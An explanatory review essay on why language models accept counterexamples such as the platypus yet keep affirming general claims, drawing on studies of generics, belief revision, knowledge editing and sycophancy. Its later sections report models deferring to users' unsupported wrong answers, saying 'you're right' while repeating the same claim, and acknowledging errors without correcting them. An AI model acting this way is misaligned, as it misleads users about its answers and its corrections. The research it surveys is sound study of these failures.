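# Why accepted counterexamples fail to revise a language model's general claims

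## What an accepted counterexample requires

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. People ask them both general questions (do mammals lay eggs?) and particular ones (does the platypus lay eggs?), and the answers should be consistent. Someone who knows that the platypus is a mammal and learns that it lays eggs normally stops believing that all mammals bear live young. A language model may accept the exception but still affirm the rule. Researchers have studied this problem under several names, including belief revision, defeasible reasoning (reasoning whose conclusions may have to be withdrawn given new information) and knowledge editing (changing a trained model so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact). Most of their experiments measure something close to the problem but do not test it directly.

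*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) reports an exchange of this sort with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. In response to short questions, the model answered that mammals do not lay eggs, that platypuses are mammals, and that platypuses lay eggs. When asked what a mammal is, it listed live birth among the key characteristics. The paper concludes that the model does not know that platypuses are mammals, at least if knowing something requires having no other belief that conflicts with it. Under a looser, probabilistic definition, the paper allows that the model does know this, because mammals mostly do not lay eggs.

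The exchange is only suggestive. The question about mammals did not include the word "all", and many careful speakers who know about the platypus would still answer no. The exchange also comes from a single small model from 2024, which is now out of date.

A stricter test needs two questions. A model shows the failure when it answers yes to both:

- Does the platypus, a mammal, lay eggs?
- Do all mammals bear live young?

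The words "a mammal" rule out the possibility that the model doesn't count the platypus as a mammal. The word "all" makes the second question about a universal claim, meaning a claim about every member of a class. The members here have to be species, because "all mammals bear live young" is already false of individual animals: males don't give birth. The claim to test is that every species of mammal reproduces by live birth.

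A model accepts a counterexample if it affirms it when asked about it directly (the first question). If the counterexample is new to the model, the experimenter should ask the second question, about the general rule, both before and after supplying the counterexample, since a model that never affirmed the rule has nothing to revise. The platypus is a poor test case because it is such a famous exception that a model could answer both questions correctly from memory, without upward propagation, which here means correcting a general claim in response to a particular case.

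### Universal, statistical and generic claims

Let F stand for being a mammal, G for bearing live young, and a for the platypus. *Know your exceptions* (Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, 2024), a paper on how formal knowledge bases should represent exceptions, gives the standard form of a universal claim, which can be written here as ∀x(Fx → Gx), meaning that anything that is F is also G. Applied to the platypus, this yields Fa → Ga. Since Fa is true, Ga follows. But the platypus lays eggs, so Ga is false, which contradicts the universal claim no matter how many other mammals fit it.

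"Most mammals bear live young" is a statistical claim. *The Language of Generalization* (Tessler and Goodman, 2019) gives the usual meaning of "most" as a rate above 0.5. Version 2.5 of the American Society of Mammalogists' *The Mammal Diversity Database* (2026) lists 6,791 living mammal species. The review *Chromosome Evolution in Amniote Vertebrates* counts five living species of monotremes, or egg-laying mammals (the platypus and four echidnas). That leaves 6,786 species, or 99.93%, that bear live young, so one more egg-laying species would hardly affect the claim.

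"Mammals bear live young", which has no quantifier, is a generic claim and can be true despite exceptions. Cohen (2002), in *Genericity*, uses it as an example of a true generic and points out that it holds of fewer than half of all mammals, because only females bear young. So it cannot mean "all mammals", or simply "most mammals". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Generic Generalizations* reports that people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about one tick in a hundred does, but reject "humans are right-handed" although more than nine in ten are.

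Linguists disagree about what makes a generic such as "mammals bear live young" true. Cohen sorts the theories into two families. In one, a generic is true when the rule it states is in force, as "bishops move diagonally" is in chess. In the other, it is true when sufficiently many of the relevant individuals have the property, though "sufficiently many" and "relevant" still need explaining. Tessler and Goodman offer a mathematical version of the second idea, in which a generic is true when the proportion of the category with the property exceeds a threshold. The threshold is vague, and listeners interpret the generic using what they know about how common the property is in other categories. On either view, "mammals bear live young" can be true even though a platypus lays eggs.

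An F that is not G contradicts "all F are G", but not "most F are G" or the generic "Fs are G". A model that accepts that platypuses are mammals that lay eggs, and still says "mammals give birth to live young", has made no mistake, so experiments that use generics need separate treatment from those that use "all".

### What one exception does to a learner that counts

A system may keep a universal claim after accepting an exception because it tracks how often a property occurs, and one exception barely changes that frequency.

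Suppose a learner starts out treating every possible rate of confirming cases, from 0 to 1, as equally likely (a uniform prior). After r confirming cases out of m, the probability that the next case also confirms is (r + 1)/(m + 2), a result that goes back to Laplace (Zabell, 1989, *The Rule of Succession*). After 1,000 confirming cases and no exceptions, this is 1001/1002, or 0.9990. One exception lowers it to 1001/1003, or 0.9980. The estimate falls by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is right because the rate is still high.

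Under a uniform prior, a universal claim about an infinite class has probability zero from the outset, so a counterexample does not lower its probability from 0.999 to zero. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) explain why in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. After n confirming cases, the probability that the next z cases all confirm is (n + 1)/(n + z + 1), which shrinks toward zero as z grows. After 1,000 confirming cases, for example, the probability that the next 1,001 all confirm is only 50%. For a finite class of N members, Zabell derives a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 1) that all conform once n have done so, which is about 15% for 1,000 of the 6,791 mammal species.

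A learner can take the universal claim seriously only if it reserves some prior probability for it, as the biologist J. B. S. Haldane did in 1932. Suppose half the prior is on "every case conforms" and the other half is spread evenly over the possible rates of conformity. The probability of n confirmations in a row is 1 under the universal claim and 1/(n + 1) under the alternative. After n confirmations, the odds therefore favour the universal claim by n + 1 to 1, so its probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A single exception reduces that probability to zero, because no exception is possible if the claim is true.

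| Quantity | After 1,000 confirming cases | After one exception as well |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next case conforms (uniform prior) | 0.9990 | 0.9980 |
| Probability of the universal claim (uniform prior) | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that the next case conforms (half the prior on the universal claim) | 0.999999 | 0.9980 |
| Probability of the universal claim (half the prior on it) | 0.9990 | 0 |

Even the learner with Haldane's prior changes its forecast for the next case by only 0.2 percentage points. If a system answered "Do all mammals bear live young?" by rounding up such a forecast, it would answer yes both before and after the exception.

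This is a hypothesis about language models, and there are reasons to doubt its simple form. Models learn from text, and people write far more about the platypus than about the average vole. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also provides some evidence of better updating. It tested models from five families that had been through only the initial stage of training, and found that the larger and more capable ones adjust their probabilities to evidence in the prompt more nearly as Bayes' theorem prescribes. However, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers do not explicitly train these models to keep a coherent set of probabilities over claims, and reports little exact coherence in the probabilities it estimated from their internal states. Models probably don't keep a crude tally, but nothing guarantees that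 they will show the sharp drop in the table's last row.

### The consistent responses

The contradiction shows that something has to go. It does not settle what. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, review the classical philosophical theory of belief revision, on which an agent should give up whatever beliefs carry the least explanatory power and information, and they note that no single account of how to choose has won acceptance. For the platypus, there are four ways to stay consistent:

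- Withdraw the claim: it is not true that all mammals bear live young.
- Restrict its scope: all mammals except the monotremes bear live young.
- Weaken it: most mammals bear live young.
- Reject the counterexample and give a reason, for instance that the report is mistaken or that the animal is not a mammal.

The failure is to do none of these while continuing to affirm both sentences.

Restricting the scope of a claim correctly is hard. "All mammals except the platypus bear live young" is still false, because echidnas also lay eggs. Sacco and colleagues describe a dilemma: a list of exceptions is likely to be incomplete, which would leave the amended claim false, while a catch-all such as "except those that don't" makes the claim trivially true and close to useless. The mammal claim can be corrected by excluding monotremes, the group that contains both animals, but many exceptions to other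 claims don't form a named group.

Rejecting a counterexample is sometimes right. Sacco and colleagues distinguish a true counterexample, which falsifies the generalization, from an error, where the instance itself is faulty. For example, if a school registers a student under someone else's ID number, that mistake does not disprove the rule that every student has a unique number. A rejection needs a reason other than "the rule has no exceptions." *Epistemology of Language Models* (2024) reports that the older model T5, when told of a wave without mechanical energy, replied that nobody could observe such a wave. A Llama model withdrew the rule about mice when told of one that laid eggs.

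Recent models can produce a consistent response under favourable conditions. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) gave models randomly sampled mathematical conjectures to resolve. Some answers that refuted a conjecture included a paragraph headed "Scope", and these often listed amendments under which the counterexample would no longer apply. In that task, however, the general claim was the whole subject, and the model had found the counterexample itself. Even the Llama model of 2024 could state the weaker claim. When Fierro and colleagues asked it to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals, it wrote that they lay eggs, unlike "most other mammals". A consistent response is harder when nobody mentions the general claim until after the counterexample.

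### Where a counterexample can enter

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for each token that might come next. To answer a question, it picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The model's weights, a very large set of numbers, determine those probabilities. The main stage of training goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. No step in this process compares a sentence about platypuses with a sentence about all mammals. Training penalizes a contradiction between them only to the extent that it makes the training text harder to predict.

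After training ends, the weights stay fixed, and anything new has to come in through the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes recent research that treats learning from the prompt alone as approximate Bayesian updating. An experimenter can write the counterexample into the prompt as a premise or a piece of evidence and immediately ask about the general claim. A user can also raise it in conversation, and the model may reply that the user is right. The conversation is also a prompt, since the software feeds the earlier turns back in with each new question, but here the model's reply may partly reflect a tendency to agree with users. In both settings, the counterexample is gone once a new conversation starts, unless someone supplies it again.

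A counterexample stored in a model's weights lasts, whether the model learned it in its main training, as it surely did with the platypus, or a developer added it later. One way to add it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts, such as a few hundred articles about a newly discovered egg-laying mammal. Knowledge editing is more targeted. In the usual set-up, as Hase and colleagues describe it, a fact has a subject, a relation and an object (Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*). The edit changes the model's output for a prompt such as "Beyoncé's latest album is" from the old answer to the new one, usually by altering weights.

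When people edit a fact in a model, they also want answers that depend on that fact to change (ripple effects) and unrelated answers to stay the same (locality). A universal claim is hard to place in either group. "All mammals bear live young" does not mention the platypus, so a method that preserves unrelated answers could also preserve this claim, even though the edit refutes it. Hase and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, which also applies to fine-tuning. They question why training on a handful of inputs and outputs should trigger whatever process the model has for revising its beliefs, if it has one.

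"Belief" here means a stable disposition to answer and reason as if a claim were true, and implies nothing about consciousness. Belief requires more than acceptance, which a single question can establish. There is some experimental evidence that the strongest current models have beliefs in this sense. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. From some of a model's answers they inferred one number, its degree of belief about the case, and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones. However, all 16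 questions about a case depended on the same unknown fact. Passing the platypus test requires two different claims to agree, one about a single species and one about every species in its class, and a model could hold each claim steadily even if the two were inconsistent.

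## "Birds fly" and penguins: when keeping the general claim is correct

Generic claims such as "birds fly" tolerate exceptions, so a language model that abandons this claim when given penguins as a counterexample has revised too much. Much of the research on models and exceptions uses generics, and some of it found models making this mistake.

### Asking again after an exception

*Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2024) tested whether seven models would keep a generic they had just accepted. ("Nonmonotonic" is another word for "defeasible.") The prompt was a short conversation in which a user asks whether "Birds fly" is true, the model answers yes, and the user then says that penguins don't fly and asks again. In control runs, the user instead gives a confirming instance ("Owls fly") or an irrelevant sentence ("Hoes can be used to cut grass").

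The generics came from two datasets. The commonsense set started from about 650 generics, with some 19,000 instances and exceptions that Allaway, Hwang and colleagues (2023) generated automatically in *Penguins Don't Fly*. For each model, Leidinger and colleagues kept only the generics it accepted when asked about them alone, which left 1,245 to 2,244 test items. The abstract set has 260 pairs of sentences such as "Birds have property P" and "Eagles do not have property P". Nobody can say whether birds have an unspecified property, so the prompt included a yes as the model's earlier answer.

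All seven were chat models from 2023 that anyone could download, including Llama-2-13b, Mistral-7B and Mixtral, so the results are dated. Leidinger and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and took the majority answer. They compared the answers with and without the added sentence using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired measurements.

Agreement started at 100% by design. After an exception, it fell significantly (at the 0.01 level) for every model on both datasets, and on the abstract set it fell to zero for four of the seven models. Confirming instances should have left agreement at 100%, but it fell significantly for every model after those too. Most of these drops were modest, though on the abstract set Mixtral's agreement fell below 10%. After irrelevant sentences, agreement fell below 50% for four models on the commonsense set and below 20% for five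 models on the abstract set. Only OpenHermes stayed above 85% on both.

Leidinger and colleagues describe the drop in acceptance after exceptions as similar to human reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with their own account, in which people still accept "Birds fly" after hearing about penguins, and only a classical reasoner, who treats the sentence as universal, rejects it. By that account, the models were wrong to give up the commonsense generics. For example, Llama-2, Starling and Mixtral accepted "Stimulants can be used to treat ADHD" on its own but rejected it once the prompt added an example. The abstract set is weaker evidence of a mistake, because if all you know about property P is that eagles lack it, it is reasonable to deny that birds have it.

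Much of this movement looks like plain instability. Repeating a question may lead a model to infer that its first answer was wrong, but agreement also fell in a version of the test that left out the earlier exchange. When a model had first rejected a generic, adding an exception or an irrelevant sentence sometimes made it more likely to accept the generic, particularly for Llama-2 and WizardLM. The experiment didn't include claims about "all birds", so we can't tell from it whether these models would have corrected a universal claim.

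### Stronger models and default rules

A generic can also be a default rule, which a reasoner applies to ordinary cases and suspends for exceptional ones. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on 20 patterns of such reasoning. They wrote 20 problems for each pattern, plus matching problems about invented kinds such as "zarpies". The models answered yes or no, and the correct answers came from expert judgments in the literature.

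Two of the patterns test how models apply a rule after being given an exception. In one, the model is told that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, but that Tweety doesn't fly. It should not infer that Tweety flies, and models got this right 87% of the time on average. In the other, the model is told that heavy blocks are on the table, that blocks A and B are heavy, and that A is not on the table. The rule still covers B, so the model should infer that B is on the table. Average accuracy was only 59%, compared with 50% for guessing, although most of the newer and larger models did well.

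Across 15 patterns on which experts agree, Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%, while seven models scored near chance and three far below it. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so the best models of that period could already keep applying a default rule after an exception.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning often made the answers worse. Among models that scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed and both versions of GPT-4o improved. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read three models' incorrect answers and found several kinds of error. In one, the model treated a generic as a universal claim and so counted an exception as a counterexample.

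In an October 2026 paper, *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues had twelve models rate 84 generics from psychology experiments and 732 from naturally occurring text. The scale ran from −3 ("definitely reject") to +3 ("definitely accept"). Six of the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion weights. At the other end of the range were Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, two 2026 reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

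Abassy and colleagues compared these ratings with a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to people's ratings of generics that ascribe a feature to a kind:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

In the formula, A is acceptability, P is prevalence (how likely a member of the kind is to have the property, from 0 to 100), and C is cue validity (how strongly the property points to this kind rather than similar ones, from −3 to +3). At a prevalence of 10, raising cue validity from 0 to 2 raises acceptability from −1.4 to +0.7. At a prevalence of 90, the same change raises it from +1.8 to +2.3. A distinctive property can therefore make a generic acceptable even when few members have it, as with "mosquitoes carry malaria".

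The models weighed prevalence and cue validity much as people do, though the pattern was less clear. Prevalence mattered less as cue validity rose in 43 of 48 statistical estimates, but only 14 of these were significant. Most of the larger models also rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, although most Canadians are. The ratings depended most on whether the model judged the statement to be factually accurate.

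These results don't fit a rule that a single exception makes a generic false. But Abassy and colleagues did not present exceptions after their generics, so we don't know whether the 2026 models would waver as the 2023 models did.

### "All ducks lay eggs"

People sometimes accept a false universal claim because the corresponding generic is true. In *Do all ducks lay eggs?*, Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011) call this error the generic overgeneralization effect.

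In their first experiment, 56 paid volunteers judged statements online, answering yes or no. Some statements were generics, while others began with "some" or "all". The results depended on the kind of property:

| Type of statement | Example with "all" | Share accepting the "all" form |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic of the kind, and shared by all its normal members | All tigers have stripes | 78% |
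| Characteristic of the kind, but found in a minority | All ducks lay eggs | 51% |
| Common, but not characteristic | All cars have radios | 13% |
| Rare and dangerous | All pit bulls maul children | 14% |

These figures count against the explanation that people round a high frequency up to "all". A far larger share of cars have radios than of ducks lay eggs, yet people accepted "all" statements of the duck type about four times as often. Leslie and colleagues suggest that generics express the mind's default way of generalizing. Judging "all ducks lay eggs" properly takes effort, and people sometimes judge "ducks lay eggs" instead.

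More charitably, the volunteers may have taken "all ducks" to mean all kinds of duck, or only the females. To test this, Leslie and colleagues gave 27 new volunteers a population figure before each statement, such as 431 million ducks in the world, so that they would think of every individual bird. Acceptance of the duck-type statements fell to 30%. These readings may therefore explain part of the effect, but the figures may also have made people answer more carefully.

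Ignorance doesn't explain the rest, because in a further experiment some people accepted "all ducks lay eggs" even after judging that male ducks don't. *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) reports an acceptance rate of almost 20% of trials, compared with about 50% when the question of males hadn't come up. The effect persisted when people could choose "some ducks do not lay eggs" instead.

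### Whether models read "birds" as "all birds"

A language model that learned from human writing might have picked up the same confusion. It might then wrongly reject "birds fly" because of penguins, or wrongly accept "all birds fly" because "birds fly" is true.

Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, looked for the confusion in the probabilities that three Mistral models assign to words. They took generics that people had written, put "all", "most" or "some" in front, and measured the surprisal of the words that name the property:

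H = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | everything before tᵢ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens that name the property, and p is the probability the model gives to each. For "tigers have stripes", the formula shows whether "stripes" is most predictable to the model after "all tigers have", "most tigers have" or "some tigers have".

"All" fitted best for about 40% of the generics, "most" for another 40%, and "some" for about 18%. A model that treated every generic as universal would favor "all" nearly every time. Some of the "all" results must be correct, since a generic like "beetles are insects" has no exceptions. When Abassy and colleagues repeated the measurement on their six small models, "all" went with the most prevalent properties and "some" with the least prevalent, so the choice of quantifier seems to depend partly on the facts. However, the method measures how probable a wording is under a model, and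 a model could assign high probability to a sentence that it would label false when prompted.

Explanations give stronger evidence of confusion, at least in small models. Abassy and colleagues had the same six models explain their reasoning before rating a generic, then compared the explanations that ended in rejection with those that ended in acceptance. "All" and "implies all" were among the expressions that best distinguished the rejections. The models were misreading the generic as a universal claim and rejecting it on that basis.

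Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested for the confusion by asking models whether "Chuck is cute" follows deductively from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". It doesn't, because Chuck might be an exception. They also asked the question with "All cats are cute" as the premise, which makes the inference valid. The table shows the share of yes answers, calculated from their accuracy scores and averaged over the 28 models.

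| Problem | Generic: is it reasonable to infer this? | Generic: does it follow deductively? | "All": does it follow deductively? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are cute. Chuck is a cat. Is Chuck cute? | 80.5% | 74.9% | 74.8% |
| Heavy blocks are on the table. A and B are heavy. A is not on the table. Is B? | 59.2% | 38.8% | 29.9% |
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. Tweety doesn't fly. Does Tweety fly? | 13.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

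In the first row, adding "all" made no difference on average. Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that the models either read the generic as a universal claim or missed the distinction between deduction and reasonable inference. Some models may simply have tended to say yes.

The blocks problem bears more directly on counterexamples because, in its "all" version, block A refutes the premise that all heavy blocks are on the table. Kirkpatrick and Sterken still count yes as the correct answer for block B, because the conclusion follows from the premises as given. But a reasoner who saw that A refutes the universal claim would stop relying on it and answer no. About 70% of the answers were no, compared with 25% in the "all" version of the problem about Chuck, which contains no counterexample. This difference is consistent with the models having withdrawn the universal claim, but they were not asked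 whether all heavy blocks were on the table. The blocks problem is also harder, so some of the no answers may be errors.

### The objection from ordinary speech

Allaway and colleagues did ask about the universal claim. They took 1,000 generics about animals and put questions such as these to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and a small Llama-2 model, each in a separate prompt:

- "All birds can fly. Yes or No?"
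- "Penguins cannot fly. Yes or No?"

All three models sometimes endorsed both a universal claim and an exception to it. For the two GPT models, ignorance of the exceptions could explain only about 7.5% of the cases in which they endorsed the universal claim, or about 2% of all the generics. These figures imply that they endorsed the universal claim for roughly a quarter of the generics, and accepted an exception in more than 90% of those cases. This is very close to keeping a general claim after accepting a counterexample, although the models are now several generations old.

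A sceptic can reply that the model is only talking the way people do. We say "all dogs have four legs" while knowing that some dogs have lost a leg, and a model trained on our writing will do the same. On this view, the model holds no false belief about dogs, and the experimenter has taken a loose sentence too literally.

The objection holds for generics, including the Llama model's answers about mammals and platypuses. It also implies that the models in Leidinger and colleagues' experiment should have kept more of their general claims than they did.

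There is some case for keeping the general claim even when the question contains the word "all". Speakers often use "all" for the normal members of a kind, or for whichever members are relevant. Many of the exceptions in Allaway and colleagues' dataset are compatible with this use. They generated the exceptions automatically, and about 63% of the top-ranked ones for animals depend on special circumstances, such as birds with a broken wing. Someone who says that all birds can fly, and also that a bird with a broken wing can't, contradicts themselves only if "all" is read strictly. Similarly, "all ducks lay eggs" is true if it means that every kind of duck does.

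These readings don't help with penguins or the platypus. A healthy adult penguin is a normal penguin and still can't fly. Reading "all birds" as "all kinds of bird" doesn't help either, since penguins are a kind of bird. Limiting "all mammals bear live young" to females also fails, because female platypuses lay eggs. These claims would be true only if they left out the exceptions themselves, and a speaker who means that should say so when asked. People make this kind of mistake too, and a model may have learned it from them, but the claims are still false.

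The test has two limitations. The model had to answer yes or no, so it couldn't say "nearly all", as it otherwise might have. The questions also came in separate prompts, so the model never had to judge the universal claim in a prompt that mentioned penguins. Its inconsistent answers therefore don't show that it refuses to revise the claim when given a counterexample.

In another test, Allaway and colleagues included the exception in the prompt. They asked models for the five best quantifiers to fill a blank, first in "[blank] birds can fly" and then in a longer passage: "Birds can fly. However, penguins cannot fly. Therefore, [blank] birds can fly." They counted how often "all" or "every" appeared among the five, across 10,488 generics. Adding the exception made these words more frequent for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2, even though the exception rules them out, and substantially less frequent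 for GPT-4, the strongest model tested. Across this test and the yes-or-no questions, the models' overgeneralization rates ranged from under 10% to over 90% of the generics. The quantifier test can overstate overgeneralization, however, because it counted "all" even as a model's fifth choice, and a model that lists a word might not assert the full sentence.

A cleaner test would use a whole species as the exception, ask whether every species of bird can fly both before and after mentioning it, and let the model answer in its own words. Tests of default reasoning over several turns keep the exception in the conversation, but most test whether a conclusion about a particular case still holds. Abassy and colleagues' study includes models from 2026 but tested only generics, so it doesn't show how often those models would still say that all birds can fly.

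## When a model says "you're right": agreement and changed belief

Users often present counterexamples to a chatbot as objections. For example, the model says that all mammals bear live young, the user brings up the platypus, and the model replies, "You're right." This reply counts as acceptance because it affirms the counterexample, but the model's other answers need not change. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree, includes an extreme case. A model said that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, and the user replied that this didn't seem correct. The model told the user they were right, apologized for the error, and said again that the wall fell in 1989.

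A person who says "you're right" normally expresses a belief. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true, because anyone who asserts something presents themselves as believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore described this puzzle in 1942. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested such sentences on 12 models. The models mostly recognized that the sentences were odd, and objected much less when the speaker was only reading a line aloud from a worksheet. The models' written reasoning suggests that they were recalling the paradox as a known rule. A model can know that assertions normally express beliefs without its own "you're right" expressing a stable belief.

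Models sometimes acknowledge a correction without acting on it, or act on it without acknowledging it. In *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged users' corrections in 93.5% of cases on coding tasks and acted on them in 86.4%. On writing tasks, they acknowledged corrections in only 84.0% of cases but acted on them in 94.3%. Small models can do much worse. In one group of tasks in *SecondChance* (2026), which tests whether AI agents recover from errors, gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error in 61% of runs and never corrected it. Both studies concern mistakes in carrying out a task, though, not claims about the world.

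### Deference to the user or weighing of evidence

Researchers usually attribute hollow agreement to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user's views at the expense of accuracy. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose instead that models revise their answers in response to all sorts of information in the prompt, which is generally useful, and that sycophancy occurs when they give a user's unsupported word too much weight. If so, the model's answer really has changed, but for a bad reason.

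They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, all from 2026, on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. For the main tests, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, ranked most plausible. The sentence attributed this answer to the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool. In some runs this sentence was in the original prompt, and in others it followed the model's correct answer, after "Are you sure?"

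Models changed their answers far more often in response to professors, textbooks and tools than to the user, although the user had somewhat more influence than a friend with no credentials. Pleasing the user therefore doesn't seem to be the only reason they changed. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source.

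Shapira and colleagues also varied the audience. They told the model either that the user would see its answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases they said the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim moved the answers by a similar amount either way. Models might have ignored the audience instructions, so the experimenters added direct questions about who would see the reply and a points game in which the best choice sometimes depended on whether the user would receive it.

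This is good evidence against the kind of politeness in which a model says it agrees but keeps its old answer. It doesn't rule out a trained habit of deference, because a habit learned from human ratings could persist when nobody is watching.

The comparison between models is more relevant to counterexamples. For this part, half of the questions were ones the model had initially got wrong, and the added sentence gave the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it is also much harder to correct. The more that instructions to resist the user reduced deference to the user, the more they also reduced deference to credible sources (a correlation of 0.87 for the four models). A developer who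 trains a model to resist pushback might therefore also make it less likely to give up a general claim when someone offers a valid counterexample.

To find out whether the two behaviors share a mechanism, the experimenters set some of the weights to zero in two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They scored each weight w by −w(∂ℓ/∂w), averaged over examples in which the model had given in to the user. The loss ℓ is higher when the model assigns its own answer a lower probability, so the score estimates how much less likely the sycophantic answer would become if w were zero. Of the billions of weights, they protected those that mattered most to ordinary answers and set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero.

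On new questions, Llama then gave in to the user 38% of the time, down from 57%. Its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed, but it learned less from reliable sources. When such a source supplied the right answer to a question Llama had got wrong, the odds that Llama gave that answer typically rose by a factor of about 460 before the change and about 17 after it. When the experimenters chose the weights again using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. For comparison, the overlap was 70 to 85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples, and about 1% when they selected for factual recall. Giving in to users and learning from reliable sources therefore rely partly on the same mechanisms, at least in these small models.

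None of this involved real arguments. In the closest prompts, the user claimed to have a reason, for example that "the relevant principle" pointed to a certain option, but didn't say what the principle was. The unaltered Llama gave in to these about 90% of the time. A true counterexample is different because the model can check it and work out what follows. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly distinguishes pressure messages, which only express disagreement, from evidence messages, which supply relevant information. "The platypus is a mammal, and it lays eggs" would be an evidence message, unlike "I don't think that's right."

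Shapira and colleagues also asked only for the letter of an option. They show that a claim in the prompt can change a model's answer to the question the claim is about, but they didn't ask other questions whose answers should have changed too.

### Wrong answers that models don't take back

A model can also fail to correct itself when it already has the information it needs. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studied this in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B). All three are now well behind the best models, so the rates at which they admitted mistakes are out of date, but few other experiments look inside the models in this way.

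They used questions that often produce wrong answers, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where she was born and what her profession was. They kept the wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it, such as by saying she was born in Chicago. Then they presented the original question again with the wrong answer filled in as the model's own, and let the model continue writing. They counted any immediate acknowledgment that the answer was wrong as a retraction, even if the model didn't go on to find a better one.

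The models seldom retracted their wrong answers. On questions like the one about politicians, Llama retracted 25% of them, Olmo 13% and Qwen 11%. On questions asking for the child of a named parent, the figures were 15%, 1.5% and 3%, respectively. Of the answers Llama retracted on the first kind of question, 90% were wrong.

To test whether the models "believed" these answers, Yang and Jia trained linear probes. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of those numbers to make a prediction, in this case whether the answer the model has just processed is correct. The training data were correct and incorrect answers to general-knowledge questions from other datasets, and included no retractions.

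The probe scores matched whether a model retracted an answer more closely than whether the answer was correct. Wrong answers got low scores if the model later retracted them, but otherwise got high scores, much like correct answers. So the model could say that Clinton was born in Chicago but still represent her as a correct answer in the context of the original question.

A correlation like this might be a by-product of something else, so the next step was to change the signal. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states after correct answers and after incorrect answers, and took the difference:

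v = h(correct) − h(incorrect)

They then used a technique called steering, adding αv to the hidden state h at the last token of the model's answer, where α sets the direction and strength of the push. Pushing towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, and pushing towards "correct" brought retractions close to zero.

Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing. Without steering, Llama ended its reply right after the answer in 74% of cases on the first kind of question. When steered towards "incorrect", it almost never stopped there, and instead added details such as the person's birthplace, which gave it a chance to retract the answer. Adding the word "is" after the answer, so that Llama had to continue, raised its retraction rate on those questions from 26% to 57%. Adding "is" made no difference on the questions about parents.

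Changing the signal therefore changed the models' behavior but didn't make them more accurate. On the first kind of question, nearly half of the answers that Llama retracted under steering were correct. Fine-tuning worked better. After training on answers followed by "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", Llama retracted 85% of its wrong answers to the first kind of question and 90% to the second, and its probe scores for wrong answers fell. The improvement was weaker on kinds of question not in the training data.

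Whether the signal should be called a "belief" depends on how stable it is. Yang and Jia use the word for a model's internal assessment of an answer at one point in a text, not for a stable disposition. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that similar internal signals shifted during a conversation about chakras as the model went along with the user. They partly shifted back after a single exchange in which the user mentioned an evaluation and the model criticized its earlier replies. A probe reading taken just after the model says "you're right" might therefore record the role the model is playing at that moment.

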